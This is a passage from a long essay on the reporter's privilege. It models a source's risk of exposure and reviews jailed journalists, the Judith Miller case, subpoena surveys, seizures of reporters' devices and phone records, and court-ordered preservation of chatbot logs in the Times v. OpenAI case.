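Unlike Spence's job applicants, who can choose to go to college, a reporter can't choose to face contempt of court. She has to be subpoenaed first, and most reporters never get the chance to prove themselves this way. Nearly every source is therefore dealing with an untested reporter and can only guess what she would do from how her colleagues behaved.

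#### Whether shield laws remove the signal

One could object that when shield laws protect reporters from jail, those who would have gone to jail rather than name a source can no longer show it, and sources may end up trusting the wrong people.

Most sources have little reason to complain about this trade. Take the earlier example of a source with *b* at 10 and *L* at 200, and assume half of all reporters would hold out. If *q* is 0.2, his expected loss from talking to an untested reporter is 20, so he keeps quiet. If a shield law cuts *q* to 0.05, the loss falls to 5 and he talks, even though he knows no more about her than before. He can also choose from the whole profession instead of the few reporters who have been to jail.

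The objection is stronger for a source with a lot to lose. Let *L* be 1,000. With no shield law, he could safely talk to a reporter who had been jailed if her time there convinced him that she was 97% likely to hold out, because his expected loss would be only 6. Now suppose a weak shield law cuts *q* to 0.05 but also means that no reporter ever gets tested. He again puts the chance that she will hold out at 50%, which raises his expected loss to 25, so he keeps quiet and is worse off than he was without the law.

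This combination is probably rare, because the law would have to protect reporters well enough to keep all of them out of jail but not well enough to reassure the most frightened sources. Those sources are often federal employees, and with no federal shield law, federal judges can still jail reporters for protecting them. Continuing to jail reporters so that sources could see which ones were brave would also be a strange policy. Justice White may have been right that a limited privilege would not reassure a source with this much at stake, but that is an argument for a stronger law. If *q* fell to 0.01, even this source could talk to any reporter who had some chance of holding out.

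## What the record of jailings shows about promises kept and broken

If a source can't tell what an untested reporter would do in jail, they can at least look at what other reporters have done there. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press keeps the fullest public record, a list of journalists jailed or fined for refusing to cooperate with a court. It has 30 entries involving jail, dated from 1950 to 2006.

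Two of the 30 entries on the list are about reporters who did not go to jail. Mark Fainaru-Wada and Lance Williams of the *San Francisco Chronicle* each faced up to 18 months for protecting whoever leaked grand jury testimony about steroids in baseball, but a lawyer pleaded guilty to the leak and the contempt case against them ended. John Rezendes-Herrick, a retired California reporter, got a five-day sentence that a court put on hold while he appealed. Without these two entries, 28 remain, covering 33 people.

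### The cases and how they ended

In 17 of the entries, the journalist spent longer than a weekend in confinement or at least had a sentence longer than that:

| Journalist | Refused to give | Time held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Wolf, 2006 | Protest footage and testimony | 226 days | Released the footage in a deal that spared him from testifying |
| Vanessa Leggett, 2001 | Research and sources' names | 168 days | Grand jury's term ended |
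| Mark Knops, 1970 | Answers about a story on a bombing | 4½ months | Served most of a six-month sentence |
| Jim Taricani, 2004 | Source of an FBI tape | 4 months, at home | Served most of a six-month sentence |
| Judith Miller, 2005 | Testimony about her sources | 85 days | Testified after her source gave permission |
| William Farr, 1972 | Sources for a story on the Manson murder trial | 46 days | Got out while he appealed |
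| Myron Farber, 1978 | Notes on a murder case | 40 days | Trial went to the jury |
| Edwin Goodman, 1972 | Tapes of a broadcast about a jail riot | 30-day sentence | Unclear |
| Reubin Clein, 1950 | Source of a leak about a councilman | 30-day sentence | Unclear |
| Lisa Abraham, 1994 | Testimony about a jailhouse interview | 22 days | Grand jury's term ended |
| Peter Bridge, 1972 | Answers about sources for a bribery story | 21 days | Unclear |
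| Tim Roche, 1990 | Source of a sealed court order | 18 days, after a brief earlier stay | Served most of a 30-day sentence |
| David Kidwell, 1996 | Testimony about a jailhouse interview | 14 days | Got out after petitioning a federal court |
| Brian Karem, 1990 | Names of people who arranged a jailhouse interview | 13 days | Sources came forward |
| Bruce Anderson, 1996 | Original of a prisoner's letter | 13 days | Handed over the letter |
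| Marie Torre, 1958 | Name of a CBS executive | 10 days | Served her sentence |
| Timothy Crews, 2000 | Sources for a story about a stolen gun | 5 days | Served his sentence |

The list doesn't explain how Farr got out. Justice William O. Douglas ordered his release in January 1973.

The other 11 entries cover 16 people, who spent between a few hours and a weekend in custody. All 28 entries together ended as follows:

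| Ending | Entries |
|---|---|
| An appeal or another court got the journalist out | 7 |
| The journalist served all or most of a fixed sentence | 6 |
| The grand jury or trial ended | 3 |
| The source came forward or gave permission | 3 |
| The journalist handed something over | 3 |
| The judge decided that jail was pointless or the names no longer mattered | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 4 |

Four of the 33 people got out by giving the court at least part of what it had demanded: Wolf, Miller, Anderson and Chris Van Ness. (Farber handed over his book manuscript but kept his notes.) Van Ness, a freelance writer, had taped an interview about the death of the comedian John Belushi, and he gave up the tape in 1985 after several hours in jail. An older version of the list, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Journalists jailed* (2001), adds that he revealed his source.

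Anderson, who edited a small weekly in northern California, gave in after about a week in jail and offered the judge the prisoner's letter. The judge didn't believe it was the original, because it was typed and the prisoner had no typewriter. Anderson stayed in jail for about another week, until the judge accepted that it was the original.

### Why the list flatters reporters

As far as the list shows, 24 of the 28 entries (86%) ended without the journalist giving in. A source can't safely use that share as *s*, the chance that a reporter will hold out against a court order.

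The rate among jailed reporters can't be applied to all reporters under court order, because those who obey never go to jail and so never get on the list. Nobody knows how many obey. If one reporter complied for each entry on the list, the share who kept their promises would be 24 out of 56, or 43%. If three did, it would be 21%. Even among reporters who at first refused, some yielded before jail was at issue. Robin Traywick of the *Richmond Times-Dispatch* ran up $1,400 in fines in 1982 and then testified to a grand jury, although she never named her sources.

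Short stays are also weak evidence, because a reporter who goes home after a weekend may have been ready to stay for a year. Since 2000, federal judges have jailed Wolf, Leggett and Miller longer for civil contempt than any other journalists. Wolf and Miller negotiated their release, and Leggett left because the grand jury's term ended.

In at least nine entries, the journalist doesn't seem to have been protecting a confidential source. Four South Carolina reporters spent eight hours in jail in 1991 over unpublished conversations with a state senator who was on trial. The same year, a Houston judge locked two reporters in his chambers because they wouldn't stand at the back of the courtroom and point out possible eyewitnesses to a crime.

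The list also has gaps. The Reporters Committee began keeping track in 1984, and all seven entries before 1979 involve jail time or a sentence of at least 10 days. Judges presumably jailed reporters for a few hours in those years too, and people forgot those cases. The 2001 version includes Sarah Owens, a North Carolina television reporter who served two hours in 1998, but the current one doesn't. Fox News' *Reporters jailed for refusing to testify* includes an earlier case from 1917, when Robert Holliway of the *St. Louis Republic* went to jail over his sources for a story about secret indictments in the coal industry.

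Employers sometimes pay to settle a case so that their reporters don't have to name a source. Wen Ho Lee, the scientist whose lawsuit led to the *Lee* decision that courts later applied to Herridge, wanted reporters to name the officials who had talked about him. Five news organizations contributed $750,000 to the government's settlement with him, and his lawsuit ended without the reporters naming anyone. The settlement protected their sources, but it gives a later source better evidence of what large newspapers can afford than of what the reporters themselves would do to keep a promise.

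### Cases since 2007

The list runs to 2019 and has no jailing after Wolf's. Judges still hold reporters in contempt, but in the best-known cases they have imposed fines. In 2008 a federal judge ordered Toni Locy, who had covered the 2001 anthrax attacks for *USA Today*, to pay $500 a day for a week, then $1,000 a day, then $5,000 a day, unless she named her sources. A court later threw out the contempt order. In 2023 Yanping Chen proposed the same rising scale for Catherine Herridge, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former Fox News reporter held in contempt*, but the judge set the fine at $800 a day.

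Federal prosecutors have also backed down. James Risen of the *New York Times* refused to testify against a former CIA officer accused of leaking to him. He lost in a federal appeals court in 2013, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, but prosecutors decided not to call him and won a conviction anyway in 2015. In July 2026, the Justice Department withdrew its subpoenas of *Times* reporters. It had also subpoenaed reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* about national security leaks, and it reportedly dropped those subpoenas too after the papers challenged them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

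None of this proves that judges have stopped jailing reporters. A few hours in a county jail can easily escape national attention.

### Judith Miller

Miller's case is the hardest on the list to interpret. She refused to testify about a source, spent 85 days in jail, and then testified about that source.

On July 6, 2003, the *New York Times* published an essay by Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, accusing the Bush administration of twisting intelligence to justify the war in Iraq. The CIA had sent Wilson to Niger the year before to look into reports that Iraq was seeking uranium there. Eight days later the columnist Robert Novak wrote that Wilson's wife, Valerie Plame, worked for the CIA and had suggested the trip. Novak cited two senior administration officials. Plame was undercover, and a 1982 law makes it a crime in some circumstances to reveal a covert agent's identity. At the end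 of 2003 the Justice Department gave the investigation to a special prosecutor, Patrick Fitzgerald.

Miller had discussed Wilson three times that summer with I. Lewis "Scooter" Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff. She never published a story about Wilson or Plame, but Fitzgerald subpoenaed her in August 2004. Liptak (2005), in *Reporter Jailed After Refusing to Name Source*, pointed out that he could have learned of her through phone records or by questioning officials. A source may therefore not be safe even if the reporter publishes nothing.

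Judge Thomas Hogan held Miller in contempt that October, and a federal appeals court upheld the order. The three appeals judges disagreed about whether reporters had any privilege under federal common law, or judge-made law, but agreed that any such privilege wouldn't help her. One of them thought it might have protected the source of a leak that was "either less harmful or more newsworthy." The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2005.

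#### The waiver

By this time the prosecutor already knew Libby's name. Libby had told the grand jury about his conversations with Miller, and at investigators' request he had signed a form telling reporters they could ignore any promise of confidentiality to him. Other reporters had already testified about him.

Miller thought the form was worthless because the White House had expected officials to sign it. This is a good objection, because an official who refuses to sign looks guilty. Officials who badly want reporters to keep quiet will therefore sign along with those who don't mind if they talk, so a signature shows almost nothing about what an official wants.

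Miller's lawyer, Floyd Abrams, asked Libby's lawyer, Joseph Tate, what Libby really wanted. The two lawyers' accounts conflict, according to the *Times*'s own inquiry, reposted by Newswatch as *A Notebook, a Cause, a Jail Cell and a Deal* (2005). Tate insisted that he had told Abrams the waiver was voluntary. Abrams agreed that Tate had said Miller was free to testify, but added that Tate had repeatedly asked what she would say. Tate also mentioned that Libby had told the grand jury he hadn't given her Plame's name or revealed that she was undercover. Miller's notes contained the words "Valerie Flame," and she took Tate to mean that Libby wanted her to stay silent unless she would clear him. Tate called that interpretation "outrageous."

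The two sides then didn't speak for a year. Miller said she was waiting for Libby to call and took his silence as a no. Tate said nobody had told him that she doubted his word or wanted to hear from Libby himself, and Abrams didn't dispute that.

#### Matthew Cooper's release

Matthew Cooper of *Time* faced jail at the same hearing, on July 6, 2005. He had helped write an online article reporting that officials had told *Time* about Plame. His employer had already given his notes to Fitzgerald, but Cooper told the judge that neither this nor the form his source had signed released him from his promise. He had said goodbye to his six-year-old son that morning, expecting to go to jail.

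Then he announced that he had just received "an express, personal release" from his source and would testify. A person briefed on the case said the source was Karl Rove, President Bush's senior political adviser. Lawyers for Cooper and Rove had spent the morning discussing whether Rove's earlier form covered Cooper specifically, and Fitzgerald had taken part.

Cooper seems to have kept his promise. He refused to testify while he still expected to go to jail, when a refusal is the best evidence that a reporter will keep a promise, and his source released him before he served any time. Both he and Miller wanted a release more personal than a form. Cooper's lawyers got one in a morning, but Miller's hadn't spoken to Libby's lawyer since the previous summer. Cooper had also testified about Libby the year before, with Libby's permission, which makes it more likely that Libby would have released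 Miller too if she had pressed him.

#### Eighty-five days

Miller's lawyer, Robert Bennett, argued at the hearing that she would never talk, so jailing her was pointless. Fitzgerald answered that nobody could know that until she was in jail. "People change their minds," he said, pointing to what had just happened with Cooper. Hogan ordered her to jail until she testified or the grand jury's term ended on October 28. He believed she already had a waiver and was choosing to ignore it.

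After two months in jail, Miller had her lawyer, Bennett, contact Libby's lawyer, Tate. Libby then wrote to her and telephoned her, urging her to testify. Fitzgerald, the prosecutor, agreed to ask only about her conversations with Libby, a limit he had refused a year earlier, and to let her black out the unrelated parts of her notes. She left jail on September 29 and testified the next day. She testified again on October 12, after finding a notebook from her first meeting with Libby that recorded him discussing Wilson's wife.

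Fitzgerald indicted Libby that month but never charged anyone with the leak itself, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Miller testified for the prosecution at Libby's trial, and in 2007 a jury convicted him of perjury, obstruction of justice and lying to investigators.

#### Whether she kept her promise

Miller wrote in *My Four Hours Testifying* that only a personal letter and a telephone call could show her whether Libby truly wished to free her from her promise of confidentiality. She also insisted that she would have stayed in jail if Fitzgerald had not agreed to limit his questions, because other sources had told her things unrelated to Plame.

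On the whole this seems right. A source can release a reporter from her promise, and Libby did. She kept her promise to protect her other sources, who would have been in danger if she had accepted the form and answered everything.

It is still unclear how freely Libby released Miller from her promise. In his letter, he wrote that every other reporter had testified that they "did not discuss Ms. Plame's name or identity with me." Miller told the grand jury that this surprised her because it might look like an attempt to suggest what she should say. If Libby released her hoping she would clear him, he misjudged her testimony, but he took that risk knowing what he had told her.

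The weaker part of Miller's defense is her year of silence. She said it would have been wrong to hound a source for permission, but having a lawyer ask Libby once more whether he meant it would hardly have been hounding. Tate maintained that Libby had been willing all along. If that was true, Miller spent 85 days in jail for refusing to give testimony that Libby had already agreed to.

#### Whether jail worked

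The obvious alternative is that Fitzgerald was right and jail changed Miller's mind. Jane Kirtley, a media law professor, said at the time that some people could conclude something like this about a reporter who had got fed up, according to the Silha Center's *New York Times' Judith Miller Released After 85 Days*.

Miller denied it. In Seelye (2005), *Freed Reporter Says She Upheld Principles*, she said she had wanted to leave jail but reopened the talks for another reason. She thought that if Fitzgerald extended the grand jury, both sides would become less willing to compromise and a voluntary waiver would be harder to get. Elsewhere she explained her decision to contact Libby by saying, "I owed it to myself."

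Miller had only 29 days left to serve when she got out. Like Leggett near the end of her term, she had little reason to give in unless her time in jail might be extended. Her worry about an extension therefore makes sense, but civil contempt is meant to work by threatening more jail time. She had declined to approach Libby for a year while she was free, then approached him after two months in jail, and it is hard to believe that jail did not influence her decision.

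Jail can therefore reveal a source even if the reporter keeps her word, because it also puts pressure on the source. Karem got out in 1990 when his sources came forward, and so did Richard Hargraves, an Illinois reporter jailed over a weekend in 1984. Taricani's source came forward too. A source may feel too guilty to let a reporter sit in jail for him or, if he is in politics, too embarrassed. Sources who chose a loyal reporter are the most likely to be exposed this way.

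Fitzgerald also gave up the chance to ask about other sources in exchange for testimony about one. Wolf's prosecutors made a similar trade two years later.

#### Whether the source deserved it

Critics of the *Times* complained that its source was part of a White House campaign against Wilson, not a whistle-blower. Miller's account partly supports them. At their second meeting, Libby asked her to stop calling him a "senior administration official" and to attribute his remarks about Wilson to a "former Hill staffer," since he had once worked in Congress. She agreed, assuming he didn't want the White House to be seen attacking Wilson. She never used the label, which was literally true but would have misled readers about who was speaking.

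Miller's executive editor, Bill Keller, said he would have preferred a case with a clear whistle-blower and a reporter "who came with less public baggage." Miller had written several prewar articles about Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. Keller and the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., backed her without reading her notes or asking her much about her conversations with Libby, because they saw the case as a matter of principle.

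Libby's motives don't matter much if the argument for refusing to testify rests on the promise. People can't usually drop a promise because the other person turns out to be unsympathetic, and a reporter who decides afterward which sources deserve protection isn't offering them much. But his motives matter a great deal if the argument rests on the public's need for news. The public gained no story from Miller's conversations with Libby, and the grand jury was investigating the leak itself. A reporter can avoid some of these problems by being choosier about whom she promises confidentiality, and by refusing to describe a source in a way that hides his interest in the story.

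Miller's 85 days in jail are less clear evidence than Leggett's 168 that a reporter will protect later sources. An official of Libby's rank could find Miller's case reassuring, but a junior employee who leaked against her bosses would have to wonder whether Miller would contact her from jail to ask permission to talk. She might do well to agree with the reporter at the start on what would count as a release from the promise, and to specify that a form from her employer would not.

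Three weeks after leaving jail, Miller (2005), in *Testimony of Judith Miller*, urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to pass a federal shield law.

### Whether jailings silence sources

Reporters often argue that court defeats like Miller's frighten sources away, and the *Times* made this argument strongly in an editorial while she was in jail. The claim is plausible, but researchers have found the effect very difficult to measure, and most of the evidence comes from asking the press.

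#### Asking reporters

*The Newsman's Privilege* (Blasi, 1971) reported the first large survey of how subpoenas affected reporters. Vincent Blasi, a law professor, questioned 975 reporters while *Branzburg* was on its way to the Supreme Court. Slightly more than half said they relied on regular confidential sources for at least 10% of their stories. Of those, 8% could say with some certainty that the threat of subpoenas had harmed their work, and another 11% weren't sure. Justice White cited these figures in a footnote to *Branzburg*.

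Eight percent of that group is only about 40 people. According to a later summary in the Columbia Journalism Review, Blasi also found that many reporters believed subpoenas scared sources off, though he thought it was hard to say precisely how many sources. So the belief was much more common than definite experience of harm. White could reasonably call this evidence weak, but reporters can usually report harm only if a source tells them he is frightened, so they can't count the most frightened sources, who never get in touch.

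#### Counting subpoenas

Later surveys mostly counted subpoenas and began partly as advocacy. The Reporters Committee started its series in 1990 to document how the growing number of subpoenas harmed the press. It sent its survey for 1999 to 2,321 newsrooms, and 440 (19%) answered. Newspapers averaged 1.2 subpoenas each and television stations 8.4. In the survey for 2001, the average for all respondents was 2.6, lower than in 1991.

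After the Miller case, supporters of a federal shield law warned of an "avalanche" of subpoenas, while the Justice Department argued that subpoenas were rare and the law unnecessary. Law professor RonNell Andersen Jones did a more careful study, *Avalanche or Undue Alarm?* (2008), which surveyed daily newspapers and network-affiliated television stations. According to the American Journalism Review, the 761 that responded (38%) reported 3,062 state and federal subpoenas in 2006.

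That is about four subpoenas per respondent, but this may overstate the average for all the newsrooms surveyed, because those that had received subpoenas probably had more reason to respond. If the 62% that didn't respond had received none, the overall average would be about 1.5.

The difference between the averages of 2.6 subpoenas in 2001 and 4.0 in 2006 could also come from the mix of respondents, without any newsroom getting more subpoenas than before. Television stations get far more subpoenas than newspapers do. At the 1999 rates, a sample in which 20% of respondents were television stations would average about 2.6, and one in which 39% were would average about 4.0.

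Subpoenas to journalists are common but very rarely lead to jail. The 761 newsrooms in Jones's count alone received more than 3,000 subpoenas in 2006, and Wolf is the only person on the Reporters Committee's list who went to jail that year. Journalists and their lawyers must have dealt with nearly all the others by complying, negotiating or getting a judge to quash them. In the 2001 survey, newsrooms that asked a judge to quash a subpoena said they succeeded more than 75% of the time, though they presumably challenged the ones they expected to win.

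Public tallies miss most of these subpoenas. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker documented 130 subpoenas and similar demands over five years, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Subpoena threats and their impact on local journalists* (2022). That average of 26 a year is less than a hundredth of what Jones's respondents reported for 2006. The number of subpoenas may have fallen since then, but a drop that large is unlikely. The Tracker can count only cases that become known, and a television station that hands over a clip it has already broadcast has no reason to tell anyone.

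Most subpoenas also probably have nothing to do with confidential sources. The high numbers for television stations suggest that lawyers often just want footage. A source deciding whether to talk needs to know how often courts order reporters to name confidential sources, which can't be worked out from the total number of subpoenas.

Jones returned to Blasi's questions about how subpoenas affect newsrooms in a second article, *Media Subpoenas*. She concluded that subpoenas substantially affected newsgathering and that Congress should pay attention, according to BYU's *Prof Andersen Jones on Media Subpoenas*. She also found that the press was poorly informed about its own legal protection. This weakens the rest of the evidence a little, because some editors may have avoided stories for fear of a legal danger that their state's shield law had mostly removed.

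#### The sources nobody hears from

Justice White's objection that reporters have an interest in the answer also applies to the later surveys. Even an honest reporter whose source stops calling may blame the latest court ruling when the source has actually changed jobs or lost interest.

A source who decides to keep quiet leaves no record, so researchers can't draw a sample of people who almost called a newspaper. They could ask government employees whether they would leak, but few would answer honestly, and people are bad at predicting what they would do. Comparing states with and without shield laws wouldn't settle the question either, since states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, and a frightened source can take a story to an out-of-state paper.

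Editors' decisions are easier to observe. In the summer of 2005 Doug Clifton, the editor of the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*, revealed that his paper was holding back two investigative stories based on documents that sources had already leaked, because its lawyers thought it would probably face a subpoena and lose.

A jailing might also affect sources in two opposite ways. It reminds them that courts can pursue reporters, which raises their estimate of *q*, the chance of a court order. If the reporter holds out, it also raises their estimate of *s*, the chance that a reporter stays silent. Suppose a source puts *q* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.5, so that his chance of exposure is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If a well-publicized jailing raises his estimates to 0.2 and 0.75, the chance is 0.2 × 0.25, which is still 5%, and he is no more or less likely to talk. A reporter who gives in raises *q* without raising *s*,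 so her case should discourage sources the most.

If this is roughly right, surveys should find no clear increase in sources staying silent after a jailing, even if sources follow these cases closely. It also means reporters can't assume a colleague's courage will bring sources back. Koningisor argues in *The De Facto Reporter's Privilege* that a source may find little comfort in anonymity that depends on a reporter's willingness to go to jail, or on a prosecutor's or judge's discretion. A federal employee who risks losing a career, and perhaps going to prison, has the most reason to feel this way and is the least likely to tell a researcher.

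## When someone other than the promiser holds the information

Even a reporter willing to stay in jail forever can protect only the information that nobody else can hand over. Her phone company has records of whom she called, her newspaper may store her emails, and the police can seize her laptop. An investigator can use any of these to identify a source without asking her to break her promise.

Custody means possession of confidential information, whoever promised to protect it. A source usually has a promise from one person, but several people and companies may have custody of something that identifies him, and an investigator needs only one of them to hand it over. Most of them never promised him anything, and a phone company has probably never heard of him.

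### The source's risk with several holders

In the basic model, the source's name comes out only if a court orders the reporter to give it and she does, so *p* = *q*(1 − *s*). Let *r* be the chance that it comes out by another route, such as phone records or a seized laptop. He stays hidden only if he escapes both, so

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *s*))(1 − *r*)

The source in the earlier example gains 10 by talking and loses 200 if his name comes out, so he should talk only if *p* is below 0.05. With *q* at 0.2, his position depends on both the reporter and the other holders:

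| Reporter's chance of holding out (*s*) | Chance of exposure by another route (*r*) | Total chance of exposure (*p*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.049 | 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.118 | 23.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |

The reporter in the last row would never name her source, so *s* = 1 and *p* = *r*, but the source should still keep quiet. He would be safer with a colleague like the one in the second row, who has a 10% chance of giving in but leaves fewer records.

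Every extra holder adds to *r*. If each one independently has a 2% chance of exposing him, two holders bring *r* to about 0.04 and three to about 0.06. So even if the reporter adds no risk, this source can accept the risk from two such holders but not three.

The formula treats the two routes as independent, which they usually aren't. Prosecutors who are angry enough about a leak to subpoena a reporter will often go to her phone company too. If both routes tend to expose the source in the same cases, *p* is somewhat lower than the formula suggests. But a rule like Justice Stewart's test, which requires prosecutors to try everything else before turning to the reporter, may lower *q* partly by raising *r*.

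### Time Inc. and Matthew Cooper's notes

Cooper refused to testify in the Plame investigation until his source released him, but his employer, Time Inc., also had his notes and emails. Judge Hogan had held the company in contempt for withholding them. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2005, Time Inc.'s editor in chief, Norman Pearlstine, decided to give the notes and emails to the prosecutor. The company did so over Cooper's objections, hoping to keep him out of jail, according to Next TV's *Judith Miller Sent To Jail*.

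In one of the emails, *Newsweek* reported that July, Cooper told his bureau chief he had spoken to Karl Rove. The prosecutor therefore had Rove's name several days before Rove released Cooper from his promise. Cooper said the handover had not forced him to testify, but by then his silence could keep little from the prosecutor except his own account of the conversation.

Pearlstine argued that a news company, like anyone else, has to obey the courts once it runs out of appeals. He had a point, and it may be stronger for a company than for a reporter, because a company can't go to jail to show its respect for the law. It can only pay fines, and a rich one could afford to defy almost any subpoena. Still, a source who relied on Cooper's word had no say in what Time Inc. would do. A reporter can reduce this risk by settling the matter with her editors before she promises confidentiality, or by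 keeping the name to herself, as Herridge said she did at Fox.

### Hannah Natanson's devices

Hannah Natanson, who covers the federal government for the *Washington Post*, had almost 1,200 confidential sources at more than 120 agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises*. In January 2026 the FBI was investigating one Pentagon contractor, Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, whom prosecutors accused of taking classified printouts home and later passing them to her. Agents arrested him on January 8, before they searched her home, so her willingness to go to jail could not have kept his identity secret.

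Magistrate Judge William Porter rejected the government's first two warrant requests because he was worried about their scope and the reporter's other sources. After five hours of discussions on January 13, he approved a warrant limited to records that came from Perez-Lugones or related to him, from October 1, 2025 onward. The next day agents took a phone, two laptops, a recorder, a portable hard drive and a Garmin watch. Even when a warrant is limited to one source, agents who seize a laptop also take any information it holds about others.

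The *Post* asked the government not to look at the material until a court had heard the newspaper's objections, but the government refused. On January 21, Porter ordered the government to preserve all the material and not review it. At a hearing a month later, he angrily asked why prosecutors had not mentioned the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts searches for material held for publication. The Associated Press' *Judge Weighs Washington Post's Demand for Government To Return Devices Seized* (2026) reports that the *Post*'s lawyer told him Natanson's sources had "dried up" since the search.

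That is better evidence of silenced sources than most surveys offer, because Natanson had been getting dozens or even hundreds of tips a day and could see them stop. It isn't conclusive, because she and the *Post* had an interest in showing that sources had been silenced, and the FBI had just taken the phone and laptops through which people had reached her.

On February 24, Porter ordered the return of all information outside the warrant. He let the government keep its claim to the limited information covered by the warrant and declined for the time being to order the return of the devices. He decided that the court would sort through the material itself because he did not trust a Justice Department team to do it. He also wrote that he might have approved the warrant despite the 1980 law, since it was unclear whether the law covered Natanson's case.

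The ruling gave her other sources considerable protection, but only when the government already held their messages. In a similar dispute, the journalist Tim Burke is suing over a secret search of months of emails and messages in his Google and Twitter accounts. The government's application for that search also left out the press law, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ's secret search of journalist's accounts omitted press law*.

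### Phone companies and online platforms

A phone company's list of calls can show that an official telephoned a reporter the night before a story appeared, though not what they said. The company has little reason to fight a demand for the list in court, and the reporter may not know that anyone has asked for it.

In a 1998 case in Denver, a judge quashed a defendant's subpoena to a television reporter named Hayden. The defendant's lawyer then asked Hayden's phone company for her cell phone records. She and her station, KMGH, found out only after the company had released them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The judge kept the records out of the trial, but the lawyer had already seen them.

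#### The *New York Times* subpoenas

On July 8 and 9, 2026, the *Times* reported that President Trump had switched planes on a foreign trip because the Secret Service was worried about the defenses of a jet that Qatar had given him. Federal agents began serving grand jury subpoenas on the reporters on July 10. An armed FBI agent served one reporter, Eric Schmitt, in his driveway at about 9 p.m., according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times national security reporter subpoenaed by DOJ* (2026).

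Prosecutors also subpoenaed phone companies for the records of the reporters, one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses. On July 14 a prosecutor, Kevin Sullivan, asked a magistrate judge to forbid one company from telling its customer about the subpoena. He affirmed under penalty of perjury that the investigation was not public, although a Justice Department spokesperson had confirmed it to the *Times* three days earlier. He didn't mention that the customer was a journalist. The magistrate judge granted the secrecy order, and the *Times*'s lawyers learned of the phone subpoenas only on July 17.

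*The Subpoena Detective* (Bower, 2026) describes Judge Arun Subramanian's questioning of the prosecutors on July 23. *New York Times v. Gonzales*, a 2006 appeals court decision that applies in New York, requires prosecutors seeking a reporter's confidential sources to show that they can't get the information elsewhere. The same test applies when they seek the reporter's records from a phone company. Sean Buckley, who was in charge of the investigation, conceded that there were steps his office had not yet taken, so it could not pass the test. He also admitted that he learned the decision covered phone company records only about a week after the first subpoenas. Sullivan conceded that his statement about secrecy was "not correct."

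Subramanian said he could quash the subpoenas or the government could withdraw them. After a five-minute recess, Buckley withdrew them. He promised to bring any new ones to the same court first and denied any bad faith. Subramanian later ordered prosecutors to produce internal communications about the case (Deese, 2026, *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications*).

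The *Times* won quickly because its lawyers found out in time, had the money to fight, and were in a court with a favorable precedent. Withdrawing a secret subpoena doesn't protect the source if the phone company has already complied.

#### Matthew Cole

Cole, a freelance reporter, is in a weaker position because his case is in Virginia, where the federal appeals court has rejected the *Gonzales* test. He and Dave Philipps reported in the *Times* in September 2025 that a 2019 Navy SEAL mission to plant a listening device in North Korea had failed and that several unarmed North Koreans had been killed. In February 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed him for grand jury testimony and two years of notes, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation*. The *Times* is paying for his defense.

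Prosecutors sought Cole's subscriber information and call records from AT&T before they subpoenaed him, as one of them revealed in an email of November 12, 2026. The request probably dates from November 2025, three months before the subpoena. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources* reports that the department "secretly obtained" the records, but the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation* notes that the court filings do not make clear whether AT&T complied. Cole may therefore have spent a year protecting names that the government could already work out.

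Magistrate Judge Douglas Miller recommended in July that the court deny Cole's motion to quash. A district judge was due to hear Cole's objections on November 19. *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026), which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press updated the next day, does not mention a ruling. In its brief for Cole, the committee objected that the subpoena covered about two dozen confidential sources. If Cole loses and still refuses to answer, he could face fines or jail.

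#### A company that resisted

Prosecutors in what appears to be the same investigation also wanted LinkedIn's data on messages and connection invitations to and from Cole and four other *Times* journalists. The order for this data dates from December 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *New York Times reporters' LinkedIn profiles targeted in leak investigation*. LinkedIn challenged the order, and on November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously found it "substantially overbroad."

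The order covered 18 months, during which the journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories. It would have exposed every confidential source they had dealt with on LinkedIn. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that judges should not approve such requests just because a company can easily compile the records. The president of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called the decision "a big deal" in the organization's *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026).

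The judges refused to cancel the order LinkedIn had challenged, but sent it back for a lower court to narrow, according to the Free Speech Center's *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (2026). That may protect the journalists' other sources while still exposing the one the government is looking for. Although LinkedIn had promised these sources nothing, it did more for them than Time Inc. did for Cooper's. Like a reporter, a company with many customers may fight to protect its reputation.

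### Conversations with an AI service

Someone who confides in a chatbot has a similar problem. The company that runs the model usually stores the conversation, and a court can order the company to hand it over without involving the model. Even if the model never repeated any of it, so that *s* was 1, the user would still face *r*.

#### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The *Times* sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper wanted users' chats as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and it worried that OpenAI was erasing those chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise delete.

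OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. Now it had to keep chats that users believed were gone, because of a lawsuit most of them had nothing to do with. The order did not cover business customers whose contracts kept OpenAI from storing their chats. One user tried to join the case and called the order mass surveillance. Wang turned him down, reasoning that she had only told a private company to keep records for a lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

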